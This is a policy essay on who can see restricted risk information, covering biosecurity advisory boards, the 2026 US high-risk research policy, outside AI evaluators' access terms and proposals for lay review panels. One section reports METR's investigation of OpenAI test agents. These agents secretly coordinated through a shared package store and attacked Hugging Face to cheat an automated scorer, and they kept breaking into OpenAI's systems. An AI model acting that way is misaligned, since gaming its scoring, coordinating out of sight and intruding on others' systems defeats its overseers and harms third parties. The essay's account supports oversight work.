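In January 2020 the government asked the board to advise on how openly it should share information about research on dangerous pathogens. The COVID-19 pandemic interrupted the work for two years, partly because members were busy responding to it. When the board met again in February 2022, NIH expanded the task to cover all the main federal policies on dual-use and pandemic pathogen research.

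At that meeting, Pamela Silver, a Harvard biologist and board member, asked whether the board would review how officials had approved particular grants. Parker, then the chair, said it would assess policies and did not need to "drill down" to individual grants. The members would therefore judge whether the system worked without reading any of its decisions. Parker's view was defensible for an advisory body with a tight deadline. Still, GAO repeatedly recommended that the department explain its reviews, and a board that examined even a few cases could have told the public whether officials were applying the criteria consistently.

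Karmella Haynes, a biomedical engineer, asked whether the board could consider relationships with community scientists and the public to rebuild trust. Parker agreed that the public had a stake and said the schedule included listening sessions. The sessions let people speak to the board but gave them no vote or access to unpublished material.

According to U.S. Right to Know's *Virologists push back on more regulation of viruses made more lethal*, many life scientists stressed the burden regulation would place on research, while the members of the public who did speak were much more skeptical that the riskiest work was worth doing. The group campaigns on this subject, so its account may favor the skeptics. The difference is plausible, though, because delays in research affect virologists directly, while an outbreak puts everyone at risk.

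NSABB's *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science* (2023) appeared as a draft in January and in final form in March. It called for one integrated system to replace the overlapping policies. One expert told The San Juan Daily Star (*Expert panel votes for stricter rules on risky virus research*) that the White House should also create an independent agency to do the reviews, but Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety specialist at Johns Hopkins, thought the wording was so vague that it might cover the kind of research that had produced an Ebola vaccine.

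The Center for Health Security (2023), also at Johns Hopkins, made the best case for involving the public. It told the government that research on enhanced pathogens could harm all Americans, who had "neither consented to nor in most cases been informed of the risk", although they often paid for the research, and that people in other countries had a legitimate interest too. This argument supports disclosure more directly than it supports giving the public a seat on a national panel. One resident on such a panel could not consent on behalf of 330 million people, let alone the rest of the world, but she could ask whether anyone had told the laboratory's neighbors about the research.

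In 2024 the government adopted a unified policy for dual-use research and pandemic pathogens that drew on the board's report. This is good evidence of the board's influence, because its main structural recommendation became federal policy within about a year. The policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025.

### The 2025 order and the policy that replaced the 2024 rules

On May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. He ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days. NIH began suspending funding for what the order called "dangerous gain-of-function research". The Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still governed the affected research in the meantime.

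Congress was considering its own changes. One Senate bill would have banned federal grants to institutions doing certain kinds of gain-of-function research. Two other bills, one in each chamber, would have created an independent board to approve funding for high-risk work.

The replacement policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), is dated July 20, and officials released it on July 28, almost 11 months late. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, at home or abroad, and for research in countries or institutions that the government lists as concerns. Experiments that might prove dangerous need further review before they can receive funding.

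The lead scientist must state in writing whether the proposal might qualify. If it might, a committee at her institution works with her on a first assessment of the risks and benefits. If an agency is considering funding the project, the scientist and committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous. The plan goes to a new national panel, the independent third-party review body, which normally has 90 days to make a recommendation to the agency. The panel may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said their proposals did not qualify. A scientist or institution that makes a false statement can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years.

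The policy partly meets the critics' requests. The new panel must publish a yearly report on its recommendations, leaving out sensitive material. It must also provide its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest, although the policy does not explicitly require the names to be made public. Both rules improve on the old review group. The panel's independence is less certain, because the agencies that fund the research will set up the panel, and its members will include government officials.

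The panel will consist of officials and experts in fields such as microbiology, ethics, law enforcement and biodefense, with no seat for the public. Intelligence agencies will have a chance to share information with it. If the panel includes outside experts, the Federal Advisory Committee Act would normally apply, but the policy doesn't mention open meetings. Much of the panel's business would involve unpublished proposals, which would give officials a reason to close its meetings.

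Residents have a better chance of taking part locally. Each institutional review committee must have at least five members with life science expertise, and the government encourages institutions to add people from the local community and their biosafety committees. Members may have to sign nondisclosure agreements before they see sensitive material. A resident could therefore read a restricted proposal without a security clearance, much as the citizens' team read the bids to destroy chemical weapons.

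But an institution can comply without inviting her. Biosafety committees, by contrast, must have two members from outside the institution. NIH is rewriting the guidelines that contain that rule, and the draft is open for comment until October 19, 2026, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

In early September 2026, the research NIH had paused was still on hold while the agency worked out its own rules. Counting from the policy's date, the national panel is due by October 18, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to form their committees.

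### A statutory board with five members

The 2026 policy gives the biosecurity board no role and does not mention it, although the board's recommendations had helped produce the previous policy.

The board's charter has probably lapsed. It took effect on April 7, 2024, for two years, and no renewal notice seems to have appeared in the Federal Register in 2026. NIH had announced earlier renewals there around the same time of year. NIH's *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* (2016) recorded one that took effect on April 7, and NIH's *Office of the Director; Notice of Charter Renewal* (2018) announced the next about two weeks in advance. On September 1, 2026, the board's official page still carried the 2024 charter, although the page could be out of date.

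The law requires the health secretary to have this board, so a lapsed charter does not abolish it. PolicyRisk's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity* reproduces the statute. But the board can't meet without a current charter, so the department could stop its work without formally ending it. Other administrations have done much the same to the oversight bodies at the nuclear sites by leaving seats empty.

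The September page lists five voting members out of a possible 25: Benjamin, Haynes, Rachel Levinson, Syra Madad and Dennis Metzger. All five were already serving in February 2022. Terms last up to four years, so unless the department reappointed them, they are staying on only until it names successors. Eleven federal officials also serve, without a vote. The last meeting listed was on November 21, 2024.

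At that meeting the board received a new task, to advise on AI models and other computational tools in biology. Some of these tools can help design proteins or predict how a genetic change will affect an organism, and the government wanted to know how they might help someone create a dangerous pathogen. NIH's instructions asked the board to consider:

- how to test whether an AI model can, and will, help with particular dual-use tasks
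- how to limit the danger from published computational findings
- how companies could check who their users are and spot misuse without getting in the way of legitimate researchers
- when to release a model or dataset openly, and when to let people use it only under controls

The last item resembled the problem the board had failed to solve in 2012. A company that runs a model on its own servers can let a vaccine researcher use it without handing over a copy, which nobody could do with a flu paper. Such controlled access might have given the board the sharing system it had wanted, but only if somebody could decide fairly who should have access.

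In January 2025 the health department named Rachel Levinson, a science policy specialist at Arizona State University, as chair. She said the board would develop a "roadmap" on AI in the life sciences, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *Department of Health and Human Services Names Rachel Levinson as Chair* (2025). She expected to draw on outside experts in AI and computational biology because the members' expertise was mostly in other fields.

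The AI task seems to have produced no public result. The September 2026 page still describes it as current work but lists no later meeting and no report on the subject. The instructions also tied the task to the 2024 policy, which no longer exists.

The White House's new policy on high-risk life sciences research applies when scientists propose to make a dangerous organism that they designed on a computer, but it does not prohibit purely computational research, even when the aim is to design new biological agents, unless a listed foreign entity takes part. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasted this with a letter from the previous month, in which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, among others, asked Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA orders. They warned that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that had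 kept bad actors from obtaining biological weapons.

The White House science office will instead convene an interagency group to monitor developments involving both AI and biology. The biosecurity board had no lay members, but the public could usually watch its meetings, whereas a group made up entirely of federal employees does not have to meet in public.

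## Who sees restricted information about frontier AI risks, 2023–2026

Officials decided what to keep secret at the nuclear weapons plants, but the companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time, make most of those decisions themselves. Outsiders usually see the restricted material only on terms a company has agreed to in a contract.

### What the companies withhold

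Five kinds of information matter most for judging the risks:

- Model weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.
- Results of dangerous-capability tests, which show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, for example. A detailed write-up could tell an attacker which requests work.
- Security weaknesses, both in a model's safeguards and in the company's own computers.
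- Incident logs. AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, leave a record of their actions and of the reasoning they wrote out along the way.
- Trade secrets, such as training methods and the amount of computing power a company uses.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave two reasons for secrecy in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026): malicious people could use some of the information, and some of it is commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, added a third in a November post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced. Explaining exactly what was speeding up Anthropic's research, he wrote, would show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger.

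The third reason is plausible, but a company would also have a profit motive for withholding any fact that would help a rival go faster, so an outsider can't tell which motive was behind a particular deletion. Hanford's neighbors had the same trouble telling whether information was withheld to protect national security or to avoid embarrassment.

Most restricted information about frontier AI risks is unclassified and kept secret by company choice or contract, so citizens need only the company's consent to read it, as with a weapons contractor's trade secrets. But they can't request a declassification review, and the Freedom of Information Act gives them no right to a private company's files.

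Outside reviewers also have to protect what they receive. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits information to a small group inside the organization. In March 2026, attackers stole one of METR's access keys and used up a substantial amount of computing credit. In May they probed its systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an entry point that staff had exposed by accident. METR (2026) called both incidents near misses. Volunteers who kept the same papers on home computers would be more vulnerable to theft.

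### Who gets in

Government testers, independent evaluators and company directors can all see some restricted information. In 2023 the UK government set up what is now the AI Security Institute to test frontier models. Its testers are technical staff. The institute depends on the companies' cooperation because Parliament has not given it the power to demand access to a model.

METR's access has grown considerably since its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and on Claude. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR did that work under nondisclosure agreements and had no right to tell outsiders what it found. Nobody formally expected its findings to affect decisions to release models. METR asked people not to call the work an audit.

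In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the raw text of their reasoning, which companies usually hide from users. METR could tell readers whether a company had removed anything important. A separate assessment, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, drew on a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that the company had cut from the public version of a risk report.

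Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often have limited access to models, limited information and little time.

Company directors can ask for more information, but they owe the company confidentiality and seldom publish what they learn. The board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, has a Safety and Security Committee. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees hold no shares in the company and choose some of its directors. Both are internal checks, and neither lets the public see what the directors or trustees were told.

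### METR's inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could exploit known software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. Some tasks were impossible because nobody could exploit the assigned flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they found they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They were apparently looking for clues about how the automated scorer worked so they could cheat it.

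These findings come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR carried out the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between July 29 and August 16, and published their findings on August 26.

OpenAI limited the team to the period from June 26 to July 13 and agreed with it on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions covered which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned, and whether they tried to hide what they did. The team was not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the company's plans for preventing another one. OpenAI said elsewhere that its agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May and kept breaking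 into its own systems after July 13, but these events were also out of scope.

Within those limits, OpenAI gave the team 1.2 million entries from the message board, which contained more than 70,000 separate messages and files, and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning. The reviewers also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data. They also could not question the model behind about 95 percent of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. The company said its own researchers could not use it either.

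Encouragingly, the team's data improved during the inquiry. On the first two visits, the team worked with about 285 agent records that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. The reviewers reported the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back and supplied a broader set of 1,196 records, covering agents that had used the board. The team then chose 100 messages at random, looked for the agents that had written them, and concluded that its records covered the agents behind well over 95 percent of the activity. Reviewers who can read only what the company selects could not make this check.

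OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text, although it had agreed from the start that the reviewers could describe the scope and terms of their work. The reviewers had quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one, so the reviewers paraphrased the others and marked them with curly brackets. OpenAI also removed details of how it had trained the main model and part of a name that one agent had chosen for itself. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the text notes it.

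Besides being able to redact the text, OpenAI gave feedback on the draft, and the reviewers changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. They disclosed in a footnote that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents had influenced some of their judgment calls, though they stood by their conclusions. Any reviewer who needs the company's permission to return will face the same pressure.

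METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI. It needed the credits to run AI agents that did much of the reading, because no human could read over a thousand records, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis, with errors that the reviewers sometimes missed for a while. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also supplied about 5 percent of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading.

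OpenAI published its own 37-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The reviewers had not seen it beforehand. OpenAI says in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the reviewers' assessment informed its analysis, and that it also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

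A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, a repost of METR's summary on the forum LessWrong, blamed OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. The criticism is fair as far as it concerns the investigation's scope, because people who wanted to know whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or why two months of earlier warning signs had not stopped the testing, had to rely on OpenAI's answer.

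### Outside evaluators inside the companies

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence", according to *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express, which carried a Reuters report.

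More than 100 researchers and heads of organizations responded six days later with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, disclose the terms of their access, do no other significant business with the company they examine, and accept no payment that depends on what they find.

In private negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI were less generous than in their pledges. Two people told Reuters that as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would pass secrets to rivals, and one idea under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. Reuters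 also saw an existing contract that let a company stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without its consent.

The terms vary by evaluator. *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA, describes three levels of access at Anthropic. OpenAI announced METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give details of two of these arrangements.

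| Evaluator | What it can see | What the company can keep out of print | What readers can learn about the gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Roughly what the company's own risk teams see, but no customer data, legally privileged papers or model architecture | Narrowly defined passages | METR may publicly dispute a redaction |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | Material for reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of a risk report | Anything, because it needs approval to publish | Whatever Anthropic approves |
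| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Models, periods and questions agreed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not findings that are merely unfavorable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected safety tests and many records of past runs | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | What it asked for and whether OpenAI refused |

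METR has six employees at Anthropic, with company computers and office space. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will work within OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them. Transluce has six weeks of access from early December, which it says is not comparable to an employee's.

Critics emphasized that difference. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the pilot did not meet Altman's September pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Her comments appear in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Head Topics' repost of an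 NPR report. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The rules on contact with employees are probably the most important restriction. Apollo can talk to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance, but if anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. It can publish what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo can report a refusal to confirm, which is valuable, but an employee who wants to say that a manager ignored a warning will not want to do so if OpenAI has to be involved.

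Employees had other reasons for caution. In October OpenAI fired three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed OpenAI had fired them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account, and outsiders cannot tell who is right.

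The companies also choose their evaluators. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These checks are reasonable for people who will handle secrets, but a company could also use them to keep out a critic.

Evaluators are funded either by donors or by the companies they evaluate, and each arrangement has a drawback. Transluce accepts only computing costs, equipment and workspace from OpenAI. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no compensation for evaluations. These groups can displease a company without losing fees, but they can only do as much work as donors will support. Anthropic is instead paying the consulting firm Accenture for evaluations by Accenture's AI business, Faculty, according to Tom's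 Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accenture has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025, which seems to be the kind of relationship the open letter was meant to rule out.

Goodfire is harder to classify. Its specialists will study the inner workings of OpenAI's models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work.

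### The White House accord and the laws

On September 29, 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other major developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The accord is voluntary, and each company finds its own partner. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its November assessments supported its commitments under the accord. The accord has therefore added little so far to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised, though it may have brought in companies that had promised nothing.

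Laws can bind a company that loses interest. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of auditors. The benefit to the public will depend on who may serve as an auditor and how much of each audit the state makes public. Under a 2025 California law on frontier AI, a developer that removes trade secrets or security details from a safety document the law requires it to publish must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret. It must also keep the full text for five years. Records at Oak Ridge sometimes went missing when contractors changed, so the requirement to keep the full text may prove as useful as the requirement to describe redactions.

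The European Union's AI Act gives officials the strongest powers. The European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. The officials and experts must protect trade secrets. For evaluations that companies arrange themselves, the EU's code of practice calls only for "appropriate" access, and Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not define the word.

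Lawsuits can also give outsiders access to restricted information. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A plaintiff can demand internal documents that no evaluator's contract covers, although a judge may seal them, as one did with the grand jury's report on Rocky Flats.

### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

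METR spent about 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Faster research leaves less time to find safety problems in one model before the next one arrives. Anthropic provided internal data and let METR interview employees. This study was separate from the new program for embedded evaluators, but it is the best test so far of what the public gets from deep access.

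According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was responsible for much of the increase. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing.

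METR had also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report, which *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares with the public one. Anthropic had told the public that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

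A citizen who read only the public version would have been misled, even though every word of it might be true. Access let METR correct that impression in print. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but added that the company might already have crossed its own early warning threshold. METR's willingness to disagree publicly with a company that controlled its access is better evidence of independence than a contract clause.

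On November 27 Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons committee on business and trade, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). She refused to give the committee the full report or the missing information, saying it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. She accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. McCandlish had said much the same a month earlier.

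### No lay members found

As far as is known, Byrne's committee came closer than any other group of nonspecialists to reading unpublished evidence about frontier AI, but Anthropic turned it down. Its members are elected politicians, so they would have been unusual lay reviewers even with access.

None of the reviews at Anthropic and OpenAI described here has a publicly announced seat for a resident, a worker or a member of the public. The evaluators are specialists, and the directors and trustees hold their posts through the companies' own governance. The biosecurity board, which the US government asked in 2024 to advise on AI in biology, is also made up of experts. The evidence that lay members are absent is fairly solid for the two companies' published arrangements, but much weaker for Google, Meta, Chinese developers and governments' own testing institutes. This is not a complete survey,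 since a lay member could be serving on an advisory panel without publicity.

The published criteria for evaluators make a lay seat unlikely under the current arrangements. Anthropic's list starts with expertise in assessing frontier models, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong, followed by independence, which means having no shares in the company. A layperson without shares would meet the second criterion but not the first.

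## Could lay members review frontier AI risks? The precedents applied

Many people want the public to have a say over AI, but very few have proposed letting ordinary citizens examine the evidence that companies withhold. In most published plans, citizens would decide what AI should be used for and how much risk to accept, while experts would read the restricted material.

Research that compares AI with nuclear technology has largely ignored whether lay members could review frontier AI risks. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field and sorted them into four subjects: the early development of the technology, international security, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. The works on domestic regulation come closest to citizen oversight, but they cover agencies such as the Nuclear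 Regulatory Commission, not the residents who advised the Energy Department.

### Proposals and trials

Several plans rely on experts. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) proposes that Congress give a board legal power to allow or forbid risky steps in a single large project to build AI with general, roughly human abilities. The board would be "civilian-led", but its members would be technical experts able to judge a developer's argument that a system was safe enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bill two House members introduced in July 2026, would make developers submit to review by independent verification organizations, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

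*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that a committee decide each case in which researchers hold back findings because publishing them could be dangerous. The committee would include at least the lead researcher, a safety reviewer with no part in the study, and an outside specialist in the subject, with no seat reserved for a lay member. It would have to publish a log entry listing the kinds of material withheld, the date for reconsidering the decision, and the members who signed it. Outsiders could challenge the restriction, and citizens could use the log without joining the committee.

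Other plans have citizens set goals. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out the values and behavior a developer wants from its models. A developer that adopted none of them would lose access to federal contracts. The council would have more leverage than the nuclear cleanup boards ever had. But a federal AI center would test the models and probably vet the briefing material, so members would get most of their facts from one agency, as the cleanup boards did.

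*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes a similar, hypothetical body in which 100 British citizens chosen by lottery spend 60 hours studying and discussing the risks of AI persuasion, and the government promises to reply in public.

Organizers have already consulted lay people about AI on a smaller scale. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that 40 randomly selected people from French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals on AI after meeting in person for four full days. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore, a political theorist at Yale and Oxford, describes a 2023 project in which Anthropic and a nonprofit collected principles from about 1,000 Americans and trained a model on them. Its answers were less biased than the standard model's in some areas. Landemore adds that a small internal team wrote Anthropic's latest constitution, in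 January 2026, with help from the model and a few outside experts.

These trials are decent evidence that laypeople can reach considered views on AI and that a company can use those views. They don't test whether laypeople can judge a company's evidence, because the organizers asked participants what they wanted, not whether a technical claim was true.

The Food and Drug Administration provides a closer precedent, because it gives laypeople seats on expert committees that review private companies' products. During the AIDS epidemic, patients demanded that officials consider their experience in disputes over drug trials. The agency responded with a program for patients in 1988, and the first patient representative joined an advisory committee in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' page *Emerging Technology*. The agency now has more than 200 patient representatives. Patients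 know things that a drug company's scientists may not, such as which side effects they would tolerate. The agency can also refuse to approve a drug, so companies have to take its committees seriously. American officials have no settled power of that kind over AI models.

### The case for lay members

Experts can estimate a risk, but they aren't trained to judge how much of it other people should bear. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) attributes this point about nuclear power to Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project. He distinguished the risk to one person from the risk to society. Specialists now express the first as a yearly chance of dying and the second as the chance of an event that kills many people.

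The risk to each individual and the risk to society as a whole can lead to opposite conclusions about whether a danger is acceptable. Suppose a new AI model creates a one-in-a-million chance each year of a disaster that kills 100 million of the world's 8 billion people. Any one person's added risk is 1 in 80 million a year, which few people would worry about. But the world would be accepting a yearly chance of losing 100 million people at once. An expert can calculate both figures but has no special authority to decide which one should count.

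In aviation, a public regulator decides how much risk is acceptable. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) cites the US standard, under which failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly safely must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. It reported that no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance like this, and recommended that developers consult the public when they do.

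The Rocky Flats case supports giving citizens a part in decisions about acceptable risk, since residents there could argue about how large a radiation dose to accept without knowing any radiochemistry. But citizens can decide how much risk to accept without reading anything secret. The case is therefore a good reason to put lay members on a body that decides what "low risk" should mean, but it doesn't by itself justify showing them a withheld passage on biological weapons.

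A lay panel might also ask about harms that companies leave out. In a 2024 survey of 11 countries, reported in Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (2026), people's views on workplace AI depended heavily on whether it would cost jobs. Industry proposals for outside review mostly cover catastrophes, so the panel would have to insist on a broader agenda than the Pantex board had to accept.

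Outsiders also ask questions that insiders miss, as the precedents show. The Cambridge board asked where a laboratory's waste went after it left the building, and found leaking wooden sewers. Michael Gibson, a union leader on the radiation board, exposed a gap in what the board had seen just by asking for a list of dates.

METR's investigators at OpenAI must have thought of asking why testing continued after two months of warning signs, but the agreed scope excluded that question, and they admitted worrying that they might discourage future invitations. A retired teacher on a panel would not have that worry, which seems a better reason to include her than any insight that comes from not being an expert.

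There is less evidence that public trust requires lay witnesses. Surveys found only weak agreement that the cleanup boards raised trust in the Energy Department, and the released records made Hanford's neighbors more worried. *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the government or industry to handle AI safeguards. That finding supports review by independent experts such as METR at least as much as review by lay members.

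### The case against

The precedents are reassuring only about leaks of trade secrets, which would cost a company money. A lay member who leaked a technique for getting a model to help with a pathogen could cause deaths. Outside members of biosafety committees kept trade secrets well, according to the committees' chairs, but most of those members were scientists. Workers on the radiation board read classified files under a clearance system that can punish leaks with prison, whereas AI companies mostly rely on contracts.

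The danger of a leak also grows with the number of readers. Suppose each reader has a 1 percent chance per year of leaking a secret or losing it to a thief. With two readers, the chance of at least one leak is about 2 percent. With 12, it is 1 − 0.99<sup>12</sup>, or about 11 percent. Having members read documents in a room and leave without copies would reduce the risk per person. Restricting access to specialists would not eliminate the risk, since Soviet spies got secrets out of the Manhattan Project despite its security, according to one of the histories in Hatz's review.

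Much of this risk is avoidable because a lay panel seldom needs the dangerous detail, such as how to carry out an attack on a model's safeguards. It needs to know how often the attack succeeded.

The difficulty of the material is a weaker objection. The Cambridge board learned enough in five months to write workable rules. *The urban right to AI* (2026), which is about AI in public spaces such as streets, makes the reasonable reply that residents don't have to set the technical parameters themselves. But the Cambridge board could cross-examine biologists who disagreed in public, whereas many of the people who know most about an unreleased AI model are bound by confidentiality agreements. Even specialists can't read some of the raw material unaided, and METR's team needed AI agents to read the records of the Hugging Face attack.

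Lay members could still follow an argument that a company has written in ordinary language. They could ask, for example, whether the company tested the model it released or an earlier version.

Some decisions must be made too quickly for a panel. In *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, Xiyue (2026) proposes that citizens decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and what officials may do in an emergency, then judge afterward whether institutions acted properly. Experts would diagnose technical incidents, because the work is urgent and specialized and sharing the details could be dangerous. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), which discusses how companies should treat AI systems that might have interests of their own, similarly argues that public input takes so long that it suits periodic policy reviews better than regular decisions. Landemore, who would like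 a global citizens' assembly, concedes that there may not be time to begin with one and suggests a quick consultation through the companies' own chatbots.

Xiyue's division fits the record fairly well but is a little too strict about diagnosis. The workers on the radiation board did judge technical evidence. They had cleared access, a technical contractor and years to do the work, and a standing AI panel could have all three.

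People who know the site boards worry that lay members may approve something they cannot check. The precedents support this objection more than any other. The Energy Department picked and briefed the members of its cleanup boards, and some boards ended up promoting their sites. An AI company could likewise fill a panel with agreeable, busy people, then announce that citizens had reviewed its model.

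Outside testing has the same weakness even when the testers are experts. Miranda Bogen, who directs AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology, said in Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) that they "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". A paper she co-wrote also warns that companies could capture their reviewers.

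*The urban right to AI* suggests paying members, rotating them, recruiting underrepresented groups and using independent facilitators. Pay would help because people with a financial stake are otherwise the most likely to volunteer. Rotation has a drawback, as term limits at Hanford showed. For an AI panel, it seems more important that someone other than the company appoints the members and that they are free to publish "we could not tell", along with any dissents.

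### Where the comparison weakens

The nuclear record is the longest one available, but AI differs from it in ways that affect what a lay panel could do:

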